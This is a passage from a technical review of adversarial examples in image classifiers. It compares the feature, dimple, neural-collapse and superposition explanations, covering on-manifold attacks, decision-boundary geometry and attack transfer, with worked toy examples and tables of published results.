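Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. The last row is the most surprising. In that row, all the dogs might be labeled "cat", so a network that had learned what the pictures visibly show would get almost every test image wrong. Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

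Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbation adds fragile features of the target class to each image. The new network learns to predict the label from these features, which also occur in ordinary images of that class, so it classifies those images correctly too.

Shamir and colleagues explain the same result with dimples. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance e below each cat and e above each guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2e and relabels it "guacamole", and moves each guacamole up by 2e and relabels it "cat". To fit these labels, the second network's boundary must pass above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole. If it passes them at a distance of e, it lies where the first network's boundary did, with the original images on the correct sides.

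The two-point example shows a gap in the dimple argument. A cat is at (1, 0), guacamole is at (−1, 0), and the first classifier is x₁ + 10x₂. The attack moves the cat to (1, −0.2), now labelled "guacamole", and the guacamole to (−1, 0.2), now labelled "cat". The first classifier fits these new labels, but so does −x₁ + 0.2x₂, which has a much larger margin. Gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the larger-margin solution, which mislabels both original points. The dimple argument therefore proves only that the second network could learn the first network's boundary.

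Repeating the experiment on artificial data that lie exactly in a plane, using only perturbations normal to the plane, would separate the two explanations. The dimple account predicts that the second network will still classify the original data well, while the feature account predicts that it will fail, because the original data have no fragile features in the normal directions.

Existing experiments come close to such a test but do not settle the question. Nakkiran (*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network without reflecting any property of the data. They do not transfer to other networks, and as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, training on them does not produce a good classifier. These examples cross the first network's boundary as other adversarial examples do, so the dimple argument would need some further condition to explain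 why a second network trained on them does not classify well. They also show, as Ilyas and colleagues accept, that fragile features cannot account for every adversarial example.

Another objection is that the experiment may work without any special perturbation. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unmodified images with entirely wrong labels, and it still classified the original test set better than expected. Wallace treats the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors. Every label in their new training set is the first network's prediction, so the second network may be learning to imitate the first. Both explanations are compatible with this, since they concern what the first network has learned that makes imitating it useful.

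A third possibility is that the perturbations contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of the 88% reached with random target classes. The traces do not readily explain the version with fixed target classes, where the visible content of each image points strongly to the wrong label.

In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same last-layer representation as a given training image. Ordinary training on a dataset of such images produced a considerably robust network, but the network had almost no robustness when the dataset was constructed using an ordinary network instead. This favours the feature explanation, since it is hard to see why these altered images would lead to deeper dimples.

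Shamir and colleagues regard the feature and dimple accounts as largely complementary, with off-manifold directions corresponding to fragile features. They think the accounts differ on what adversarial training does. In the feature account it makes a network rely on different features, while in the dimple account it keeps a similar boundary and deepens the dimples.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of adversarial training for normally distributed classes, in a slightly simplified form. The learned means stay correct, but the learned variance in a direction with true variance λ is too large by a factor of

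1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is smaller when the allowed perturbations are larger. With L = 100, this factor is 1.02 for x₁ in the example above and about 110 for x₂. The weight on x₂ therefore drops from 300 to 2.7, while the weight on x₁ hardly changes. Here the features stay the same and the classifier depends much less on the fragile one, which one could equally describe as moving the boundary away in the low-variance direction.

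### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold so that they did not have to estimate it. The images in this dataset, FONTS, show the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a program. To find the point on the manifold closest to an attacked image, they searched over these transformations while keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The closest point was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the image directly away from the manifold. They got the same result on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, where they estimated the manifold around an image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

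These results show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but a random step would do almost the same, as with the angles measured on circles. In 784 dimensions, a random step that starts in a 50-dimensional subspace moves away from the subspace by about 97% of the step's length.

Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold. For EMNIST and for clothing images, they trained a separate image generator for each class and perturbed the generator's latent code instead of the pixels. They used the generator for the correct class to try to ensure that the altered picture kept its true label. Successful attacks, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

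Stutz and colleagues regard a misclassified image on the manifold as an ordinary generalisation error found by an attacker, because the data could have contained that image. Their main evidence comes from networks trained on 250 to 40,000 images. Larger training sets reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but with ordinary training they had almost no effect on the success rate of unrestricted attacks. More images constrain a network along the manifold but not across it, as in the theory of flat subspaces.

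Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also lowered the test error, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was largest on FONTS, where the manifold was exact, and disappeared on the clothing images, where the generators were less accurate. Gilmer and colleagues' results on spheres are compatible with this view of on-manifold errors, but they also show that such errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to typical points.

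Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, that attacks on the manifold succeed more often than attacks off it. They also used image generators, and compared an attack on the generator's latent code with an ordinary attack on the pixels. The table shows classification accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

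| Dataset | Ordinary training, pixel attack | Ordinary training, code attack | Adversarial training, pixel attack | Adversarial training, code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

For networks with ordinary training, the code attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. The large differences were in adversarially trained networks, which is less surprising because they had been trained against the pixel attack but not the code attack. Networks trained against the code attack showed the reverse pattern. On MNIST, one kept 96.8% accuracy under the code attack but only 2.1% under the pixel attack. Training on both attacks gave high accuracy against both on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it gave about 50% accuracy against the pixel attack and 29%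 against the code attack.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The attack limits explain part of the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.1 in the generator's code. The two limits have different units, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to the code can produce a large change in the picture. A larger code limit would make the on-manifold attack look stronger without any change in the network. The code attack also replaces the photograph with the generator's reconstruction of it, so a poor reconstruction could cause some errors before the attack changes the code.

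A fixed limit can also hide which attack needs the smaller change, because both may succeed on almost every image. The 8/255 limit allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.7, more than five times the average length at which Shamir and colleagues' unrestricted attacks succeeded. Shamir and colleagues instead measured the shortest successful perturbation, using the same unit for both kinds of attack.

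Xiao and colleagues' second experiment is a fairer comparison because it also measured both kinds of attack in the same unit, Euclidean distance. They computed the principal components of each CIFAR-10 class and confined attacks to the directions with the most variance or the least. An ordinarily trained network kept 12% accuracy against attacks in the 500 highest-variance directions and 22% against attacks in the 500 lowest-variance directions. An unrestricted attack reduced accuracy to about 5%.

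This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, who found that on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 had to be six times as long as attacks normal to the manifold. But they compared 128 tangent directions with 2,944 normal ones, whereas Xiao and colleagues used 500 of each. Both results are possible if the network is at least roughly as sensitive per direction along the manifold as across it, and there are many more directions across it. The larger number of normal directions matters in practice because an unrestricted attacker can combine them, but sensitivity per direction is a better measure for studying what the network has learned.

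The estimates of the manifold also differ. Pope and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is at most 26. If they are right, at least 474 of Xiao and colleagues' 500 high-variance directions, and at least 102 of the 128 directions from Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder, are normal to the manifold at any image. Both "on-manifold" attacks may therefore leave the manifold, though only in directions in which images vary noticeably.

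The norm affects the direction of an attack as well as its size. A Euclidean attack follows the gradient and mostly changes the pixels that matter for the decision, often around the edges of the object. A maximum-norm attack typically changes every pixel by the same amount, however small its gradient. On handwritten characters, this alters background pixels that are black in every real image, so the attack almost inevitably moves the image off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues used mainly maximum-norm attacks, with a large limit of 0.3 per pixel, so their attacks would tend to look closer to perpendicular to the manifold than Euclidean ones.

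The results are easier to reconcile for adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues derived the same variance formula as Ilyas and colleagues, and point out that adversarial training mainly protects the directions with the least variance. Shamir and colleagues likewise predict that deeper dimples lengthen attacks normal to the manifold but leave the length of tangent attacks about the same, so successful attacks have a larger tangent component. Xiao and colleagues tested this directly with principal components, but their results are hard to use. They report 73% accuracy under the unrestricted Euclidean attack, but 59% and 66% under attacks confined to 1,000 directions. Accuracy should be higher under the confined attacks, unless the attacks had different limits.

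### Boundary distance in fifty directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of the boundary itself in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest Euclidean perturbation that changes the predicted class, then for the shortest one orthogonal to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by these perturbations.

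In a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, a step of 0.25 changed the predicted class of about 98 of the 100 images in the first direction and about 89 in the tenth. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly as directions were added, and the boundary usually remained close between the searched directions. Even the fiftieth perturbation was typically too faint to notice.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary much further from the images. A step of 0.5 in the first direction changed the predicted class of every image in the ordinary network, but only about 28 of 100 in the adversarially trained one. The same step in the tenth direction changed about 4 of 100 in the adversarially trained network. The pattern was similar in a larger network with a different architecture, and the training method mattered far more than the architecture.

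The averages for random directions are somewhat too low, because Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which are likely to be further away. In the ordinary network, this could have excluded up to 60% of the directions sampled.

These findings support the claim that the boundary lies close to images in many directions. Paiton and colleagues did not estimate the image manifold, but if its dimension is at most 26, a 50-dimensional subspace cannot fit inside the tangent space, so the boundary must be close in some directions that leave the manifold. The measurements cannot show whether most of the 50 directions are nearly normal to the manifold, or whether the boundary runs parallel to it between images. Paiton and colleagues measured networks only after training, so they did not test the clinging phase either.

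The simplest version of the dimple picture, with one nearly flat boundary between each pair of classes, allows too few directions. A CIFAR-10 image would have nine boundaries around it, one for each other class. An exact search would find at most nine orthogonal directions that reach them, since any further direction would run parallel to all nine. Fifty close directions therefore mean that the boundaries curve considerably, unless the search missed the shortest perturbations by a wide margin.

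Paiton and colleagues measured this curvature on 50 of the images, using networks with a smooth activation function. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more curved in the directions found by the attack than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places.

This is some evidence against the claim that adversarial training only deepens the dimples. Doubling a dimple's depth without changing its width roughly doubles its curvature, and Shamir and colleagues themselves expect sharper turns. But a dimple's curvature would appear along the manifold, in a few dozen directions at most, while the averages cover about 3,000 directions. Measuring the curvature in estimated tangent directions, before and after adversarial training, would be a much better test.

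### When an attack transfers to another network

Attackers often lack access to the network they want to fool, so they train a substitute and hope that its adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that transfer happens because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images also tended to be fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their model leaves open, and suggest that the common shape of the image manifold may partly explain it.

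Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, turn this suggestion into a theorem. They represent a two-class classifier as the product of two functions. The first is positive near the examples that the network has learned as one class and negative near those of the other. The second depends only on the distance D from the learned manifold and has the form

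(r − D) / (r + D).

The classifier's output is positive within a distance r of the manifold and negative beyond that distance, so the predicted class changes when an input moves further than r from the manifold.

Suppose the two classes are at least 2λ apart, the attack is no longer than λ, and the substitute and the target have exactly the same second function. Then every adversarial example of the substitute transfers to the target, provided it starts from an image in the region the substitute has learned. A step of at most λ cannot bring the input closer to the opposite class, so it cannot change the sign of the first function. The second function must therefore have changed sign, and because the target shares it, the target's answer changes too. This holds even if the substitute misclassifies the starting image, which fits earlier experiments in which inaccurate substitutes still produced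 useful attacks.

Chen and Liu also prove that an off-manifold adversarial example exists at every image if r is smaller than a constant that plays the same role as the manifold's reach. On a more tightly curved manifold, a step normal to the surface may come near another part of it and have no effect. They suggest this as one reason transfer attacks often fail.

The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that both networks share the second function, which amounts to assuming that they make the same mistakes away from the data. It does not explain why separately trained networks would do so. For ReLU networks that only approximate these products, the guarantee weakens to a bound on the target's confidence in its original answer, and the prediction may not change. Constructing such networks also requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the ambient dimension.

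The second function is also unrealistic because it treats all normal directions alike. A random normal step slightly longer than r would change the class as reliably as a carefully chosen one. In real networks, random noise is much less likely to change the class than an adversarial perturbation of the same length.

Attacks that rely on leftover starting weights, by contrast, should rarely transfer between networks. Two networks with independent starting weights have nearly orthogonal normal gradients. With 752 normal directions, a step along one network's normal gradient typically affects the other network only about 4% as much as an equal step along that network's own gradient. Attacks that do transfer probably use directions that training makes sensitive, such as the class averages in the cluster theorem or the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues.

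## Class features that collapse to points but remain sensitive

The decision boundary of an ordinary image classifier lies close to photographs in many directions, yet the classes look well separated inside the network. By the end of training, the last-layer features (the activations from which a final linear step computes the class scores) form one tight cluster per class, and the clusters are evenly spread out. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this state neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and argued that it makes networks more robust.

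### The collapsed arrangement

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three standard designs of image classifier on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. As training continued, the features of all the training images in a class converged on their mean. The class means, measured from the average of all features, approached equal lengths, and the angles between them became nearly equal. The final layer's weights for each class came to point in the direction of that class's mean, so the network came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

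With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and those of ten classes are 96.4 degrees apart. The means add up to zero, so they span C − 1 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is nine of the 512 dimensions in the last layer of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier.

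To test robustness, Papyan and colleagues estimated the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class of each of 100 test images, for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network design. They divided the perturbation's length by the length of the image. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few combinations account for most of the improvement. Other things also changed during these epochs, including the step size and the weights of every layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse.

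Collapse also describes only the features of the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a ResNet-18's features for CIFAR-10 test images do not collapse. In several settings, more collapse on the training data coincided with worse performance on new data.

### Why the training objective favours collapse

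Most of the theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model, which lets the optimiser place each training example's features anywhere, whether or not a network could compute them from the input. In this model, the collapsed arrangement is the best one. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves a similar result for two real architectures, transformers and residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. If the training objective penalises large weights, every network that minimises it is approximately collapsed, and the approximation improves with depth.

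A rough calculation shows why depth helps. Suppose that moving the features of the training examples to their class points requires a total displacement of 1. With L blocks, each block moves them by only 1/L, which takes weights of about that size. The sum of squared weights is then about L × 1/L² = 1/L, so a very deep network can move the features to any position while keeping this sum close to zero. In blocks with two layers of weights, each layer needs weights of about 1/√L, and the sum of squares no longer shrinks with depth. This fits the theorem for such blocks, which requires the weight penalty to weaken as the network gets deeper.

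The theorem describes the minimum of the objective but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it. It also concerns only the features of the training examples. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the unconstrained features model seems unable to handle perturbed inputs, because it contains no inputs.

### Constant along the data, unconstrained across them

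Suppose collapse is perfect and holds along the whole manifold of each class, not just at the training examples. The features then stay the same when an input moves along the manifold, so the Jacobian maps every tangent direction to zero. Collapse does not restrict the Jacobian in normal directions. Any remaining sensitivity to very small steps therefore comes entirely from movement off the manifold.

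A function of two inputs is enough to show this. Let the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, with one class between x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1.5 and the other between −1.5 and −0.5. Let the network compute a single feature,

φ(x₁, x₂) = tanh(20x₁) + 10x₂.

The function tanh is nearly flat except close to zero, so the feature is within five billionths of 1 for the whole first class and of −1 for the whole second class. Two opposite points are the collapsed arrangement for two classes. At (0.5, 0), where the first class comes closest to the second, the feature's slope is about 0.0000002 along the data and 10 across it.

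As with the separator x₁ + 10x₂, a normal step of 0.1 from (1, 0) reaches the decision boundary, and a step of 0.2 lowers the feature to −1, the point to which the other class has collapsed. Removing the term 10x₂ eliminates the sensitivity to normal steps but leaves the feature of every data point unchanged, so we cannot distinguish the two networks by any measurement of collapse on these data.

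*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) interprets vanishing variation within a class more favourably, as extreme robustness, by treating the examples of the class as perturbations of the class mean. This is a fair description of how the network handles differences between real examples of a class, which run along the data manifold. The network φ is also extremely robust in this sense.

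Measured collapse limits the slope of φ in directions where the data vary noticeably, but constrains it little in others. If x₂ contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance of φ within each class rises to 1% of the variance between classes. More generally, if the within-class variance is at most a fraction ρ of a between-class variance of 1, the slope in a direction with noise σ is at most about √ρ/σ. This limit applies only if new examples collapse as tightly as the training examples, which is not the case for CIFAR-10.

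The optimality theorem of Súkeník and colleagues leaves the same freedom. Their objective does not penalise the weights of the first layer, W₀. Suppose the training inputs lie in a flat subspace, v is a unit vector normal to it, and x and x′ are training examples of different classes. For any small ε, we can replace W₀ with

W₀ + (W₀(x′ − x)/ε − W₀v) vᵀ.

The added term is zero for every training input, because vᵀ maps everything in the subspace to zero. The features, the loss and the penalty stay the same, so if the original network was optimal, the new one is too. But at x + εv the new first layer computes what the old one computed at x′, so the network assigns the perturbed input to the wrong class. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, some optimal, collapsed networks misclassify inputs under arbitrarily small perturbations. A penalty on W₀ would exclude this construction, for the same reason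 that weight decay removes leftover normal weights.

Comparing sensitivity between networks requires derivatives. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, use the matrix JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of a representation. For a small step v, the squared change in the representation is vᵀJᵀJv. At (1, 0), the matrix for φ has an entry of almost zero for x₁ and 100 for x₂. They averaged such matrices over CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18s with ordinary and robust training, then used the differences to design image deformations to which the two groups would respond differently. On new images, the deformations separated ordinary networks from three kinds of robust network with average scores of 0.99 to 1.22, compared with 0.28 between two of the robust kinds. This experiment shows that training changes sensitivity, but because the deformations were smooth, it does not show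 that the change is in directions that leave the data.

### Collapsed networks under attack

Su and colleagues tested whether collapse persists under adversarial attack. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until the training features had collapsed. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, under the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value. For comparison, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which has about the same Euclidean length as the largest allowed attack.

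The noise hardly affected the collapsed arrangement, but under the attack the features of each true class no longer gathered at a point, and the class means no longer had equal lengths or equal angles between them. Experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, gave the same result. Weaker attacks, with limits of 2/255 and 4/255, did less damage.

The attacked features still had some structure. When Su and colleagues grouped them by the class the network now predicted, the mean of each group was about 11 degrees from that class's original mean, compared with 96 degrees between classes. They call this "cluster leaping", because the features seem to jump from one collapsed point to another.

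The small angle is weaker evidence than it looks because it is measured between averages. For a confident error, the loss is highest when the feature points both towards the new class and away from the old one, which puts it about 42 degrees from the new class's mean. If the images in a group came equally from the other nine classes, these deviations would cancel, and the group's mean would point exactly towards the new class even if every feature were 42 degrees off.

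Su and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they attacked every image of one class so that the network would assign it to the next class in a fixed order. All of these attacks succeeded, and the mean features closely matched the directions of the target classes, although their lengths varied and the features within each group remained scattered. A strong attack of this kind should produce a close match, because the loss for a chosen target is lowest in the direction of that target's mean. The result still shows how sensitive a collapsed network can be, since a change of 8/255 per colour value is enough to move the features from one class to another, as the step of 0.2 did in the example with φ.

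Adversarial training, by contrast, produced collapse on both clean and attacked training images. The class means were the same for both, though the attacked images were scattered somewhat more widely around them. Adversarial training treats each perturbed copy as an ordinary training example of its class, so it pushes the copies towards collapse too. Clean and attacked images also share one final layer, whose weights line up with the class means, which helps to explain why the means coincide. Here collapse limits sensitivity off the manifold, because the collapsed examples include points off it.

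This limit holds only near the training images. The adversarially trained networks correctly classified every attacked training image but fewer than 40% of attacked test images. The features of attacked test images also did not form the collapsed arrangement.

Another method, TRADES, produced robust networks without collapse. Its objective adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the network's predicted probabilities for the clean image and for a perturbed copy. Su and colleagues trained until both terms were close to zero. The variation within classes remained roughly ten times as large as after adversarial training, and the class means did not approach equal angles. The table summarises the results on training images.

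| Training method | Collapse on clean images | Collapse on attacked images | Resists attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes, less tightly | Yes |
| TRADES | No | No | Yes |

Collapse on clean images is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Adversarial training rewards a confident correct prediction on a perturbed copy of an image, which pulls the copy's features towards the class mean. The TRADES penalty only requires similar predictions for the copy and the original, which may explain why the two methods differ.

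### How an attack grows through the layers

Su and colleagues also measured where in the network the damage occurs. At each layer, they computed each class's mean activations on clean training images and built a classifier that chooses the nearest mean. In networks with ordinary training, the early-layer classifiers still labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly in both the training and test sets. This accuracy disappeared in later layers. Attacked images also clustered as tightly as clean ones in the early layers.

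The attack seems to change early activations only slightly, and later layers then amplify the change. But the 40% does not measure how robust the early layers are, because the attack targeted the full network's output. A direct attack on an early layer's nearest-mean classifier would probably be more effective. Su and colleagues therefore caution against comparing the 40% directly with results for the early layers of adversarially trained networks, which scored lower on attacks designed for those networks.

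### Training for compact and separated features

Several recent defences rely on the opposite idea, that compact and well-separated features make a network robust. For example, *3D-ANC*, a 2025 defence for three-dimensional point clouds, was inspired by neural collapse and is designed to spread the class centres at equal angles. The idea can be judged from the attack results reported for two other methods.

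Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time, freezing each layer before training the next. For each layer, they divide the average squared distance between examples of different classes by the average squared distance between examples of the same class. The layer's loss penalises deviation of this ratio from a chosen target, and a second term rewards correct classification by a temporary final layer with fixed random weights.

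The target ratio is only slightly above 1, so examples of the same class remain almost as far apart as examples of different classes. Perfect collapse would make the ratio infinite. The method's robustness results are therefore not evidence for collapsed features.

Ren and colleagues tested a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. As the attacks grew stronger, it lost accuracy more slowly than a network with ordinary training. Its deeper layers were the most robust, whereas Su and colleagues found the reverse in ordinary networks. The two findings are compatible because the training methods and the attacks differed. Ren and colleagues used random noise and a one-step attack in their main tests.

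If the function bends within the allowed distance, a single step along the gradient can miss errors that an iterative attack would find by recomputing the gradient at each step. A network can therefore appear more robust just because its loss is more curved around the data. Random noise is an even weaker test, since it hardly affected the collapsed networks that the iterative attack defeated completely.

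Ren and colleagues also attribute the robustness to the smoothness of the representation, which they infer from how the variance of the features falls off across principal components. These components come from the features of data, so they describe how the network arranges the examples it normally receives. Adding a term like 10x₂ to the representation would leave the components unchanged.

The other method's results depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) assigns each class its own block of last-layer features and penalises activity outside the block. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the penalty suppresses the remaining twelve for all classes. Features of different classes are then orthogonal.

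On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method did better than ordinary training under random noise and a one-step attack with perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It did about as well as ordinary training under 20-step projected gradient descent. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the imposed geometry does not change the network's local curvature in a way that resists iterative attacks. The method helped most clearly against wrong labels in the training data. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-100, it reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training.

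They also prove a certificate of robustness. If h is the feature vector of an example with correct class y, and w_y and w_k are the final layer's weights for class y and another class k, no change δ to the features can alter the decision as long as its length is below the smallest value of

w_y·h / ‖w_y − w_k‖

over all other classes k. The proof assumes that each class's features and weights stay within the class's block. But δ is a change to the features, and an attacker changes the image. If the network stretches small changes to the image by a factor of up to S, the certificate guarantees safety only for image perturbations shorter by that factor. The method does not limit S in directions that leave the data. In the example with φ, the features have to change by 1 to reach the boundary, which sounds safe, but S is 10 and a step of 0.1 is enough.

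### More features than dimensions

Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept, such as "has wheels", that the layer represents as a direction in its activation space. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

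Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 100 feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of any one direction with the other 99 sum to 100/20 − 1 = 4. A perturbation of total length 0.5 that changes the other features in proportion to their overlaps with a target feature shifts the target's reading by √4 × 0.5 = 1, as much as switching it fully on. If the overlaps are of similar size, each of the other features changes by only about 0.05.

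Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. This would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they combine many unrelated features. It would also mean that making a network more robust limits how many features it can represent, because a network can represent fewer features without superposition.

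Gorton and Lewis first experimented with a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Such a network stores more features when the features are sparser. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked them with perturbations 10% as long as a typical input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and roughly halved interference.

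The attack took only one gradient step, although a second attack, calculated from the known weights, gave a similar trend. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which makes the networks harder to compare. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so other factors must also affect robustness.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, because its features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Adversarial training made ResNet-18 activations easier to reconstruct from the same number of entries, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, regardless of how many features share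 those directions. They acknowledge that they could not change the superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes.

### Interference in the final layer

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unknown features by studying the final layer, where each class's weights serve as its feature direction. The paper first introduces an artificial task in which every input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. This rule gives the true class of any perturbed input. A linear network has to solve the task after compressing the input to m dimensions.

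If m is smaller than k, the class directions interfere. The best Euclidean attack from class j to class k changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and w_k − w_j, the difference between the two classes' weights. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match adds little support for superposition, because the best attack on any linear network is determined by its weights.

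In the control experiments, when m equalled k, the network could give each class its own orthogonal direction. 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose. These experiments show that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples.

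The same task may explain why attacks transfer between networks. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Unlike leftover starting weights, interference can therefore produce attacks that transfer if the data determine how the features are arranged.

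For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer before the final one. If class features interfere, an attack meant to turn a truck into a car should also raise or lower the scores of uninvolved classes, such as horse and ship, depending on how the classes' directions overlap. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects.

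| Width of the narrow layer, relative to the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Geometry explains part of this trend. At a relative width of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 network's features can move in only two dimensions. Even a random move in that plane would give a correlation of roughly 0.6 if it favoured the new class over the old one. The correlations also describe how an attack affects other classes, not how easily it succeeds.

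Strong weight decay can compress features even without an inserted narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in CIFAR-10 networks without the extra layer, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the features' variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. In flat-subspace theory, weight decay instead reduces vulnerability by removing sensitivity left over from the initial weights. Both effects could occur in one network, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which affects its robustness more.

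Neural collapse limits how much of a network's adversarial vulnerability interference in the final layer can explain. In a perfectly collapsed classifier with ten classes, every pair of class directions has a cosine of −1/9, so the overlaps are small and an attack on one pair is predicted to have no side effects on the other classes. The CIFAR-10 transformer with a ten-dimensional layer came close to this, with an average overlap of 0.12. But the collapsed networks of Su and colleagues were completely vulnerable. If superposition caused that vulnerability, it must have been among features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

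### How interference leaves the data manifold

Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks based on interference will generally be off-manifold, because natural data never activate features in the combinations these attacks require. For example, suppose each of 100 features is active in 10% of inputs. A typical input has ten active features, which can vary, and ninety that are zero. Most of the data therefore lie on low-dimensional pieces, one for each combination of active features. An attack that changes the ninety inactive features by 0.05 each, raising some and lowering others, moves the input about 0.05 × √90 ≈ 0.47 away from its piece, in a direction normal to it.

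Unlike the normal directions of a flat subspace, each of these directions occurs on its own in the data, because every feature is active in some training examples. Training therefore adjusts all the weights, and principal component analysis would find no empty directions to remove. Smaller starting weights would not reduce the sensitivity either, because it comes from features that the network needs and must represent in too few dimensions.

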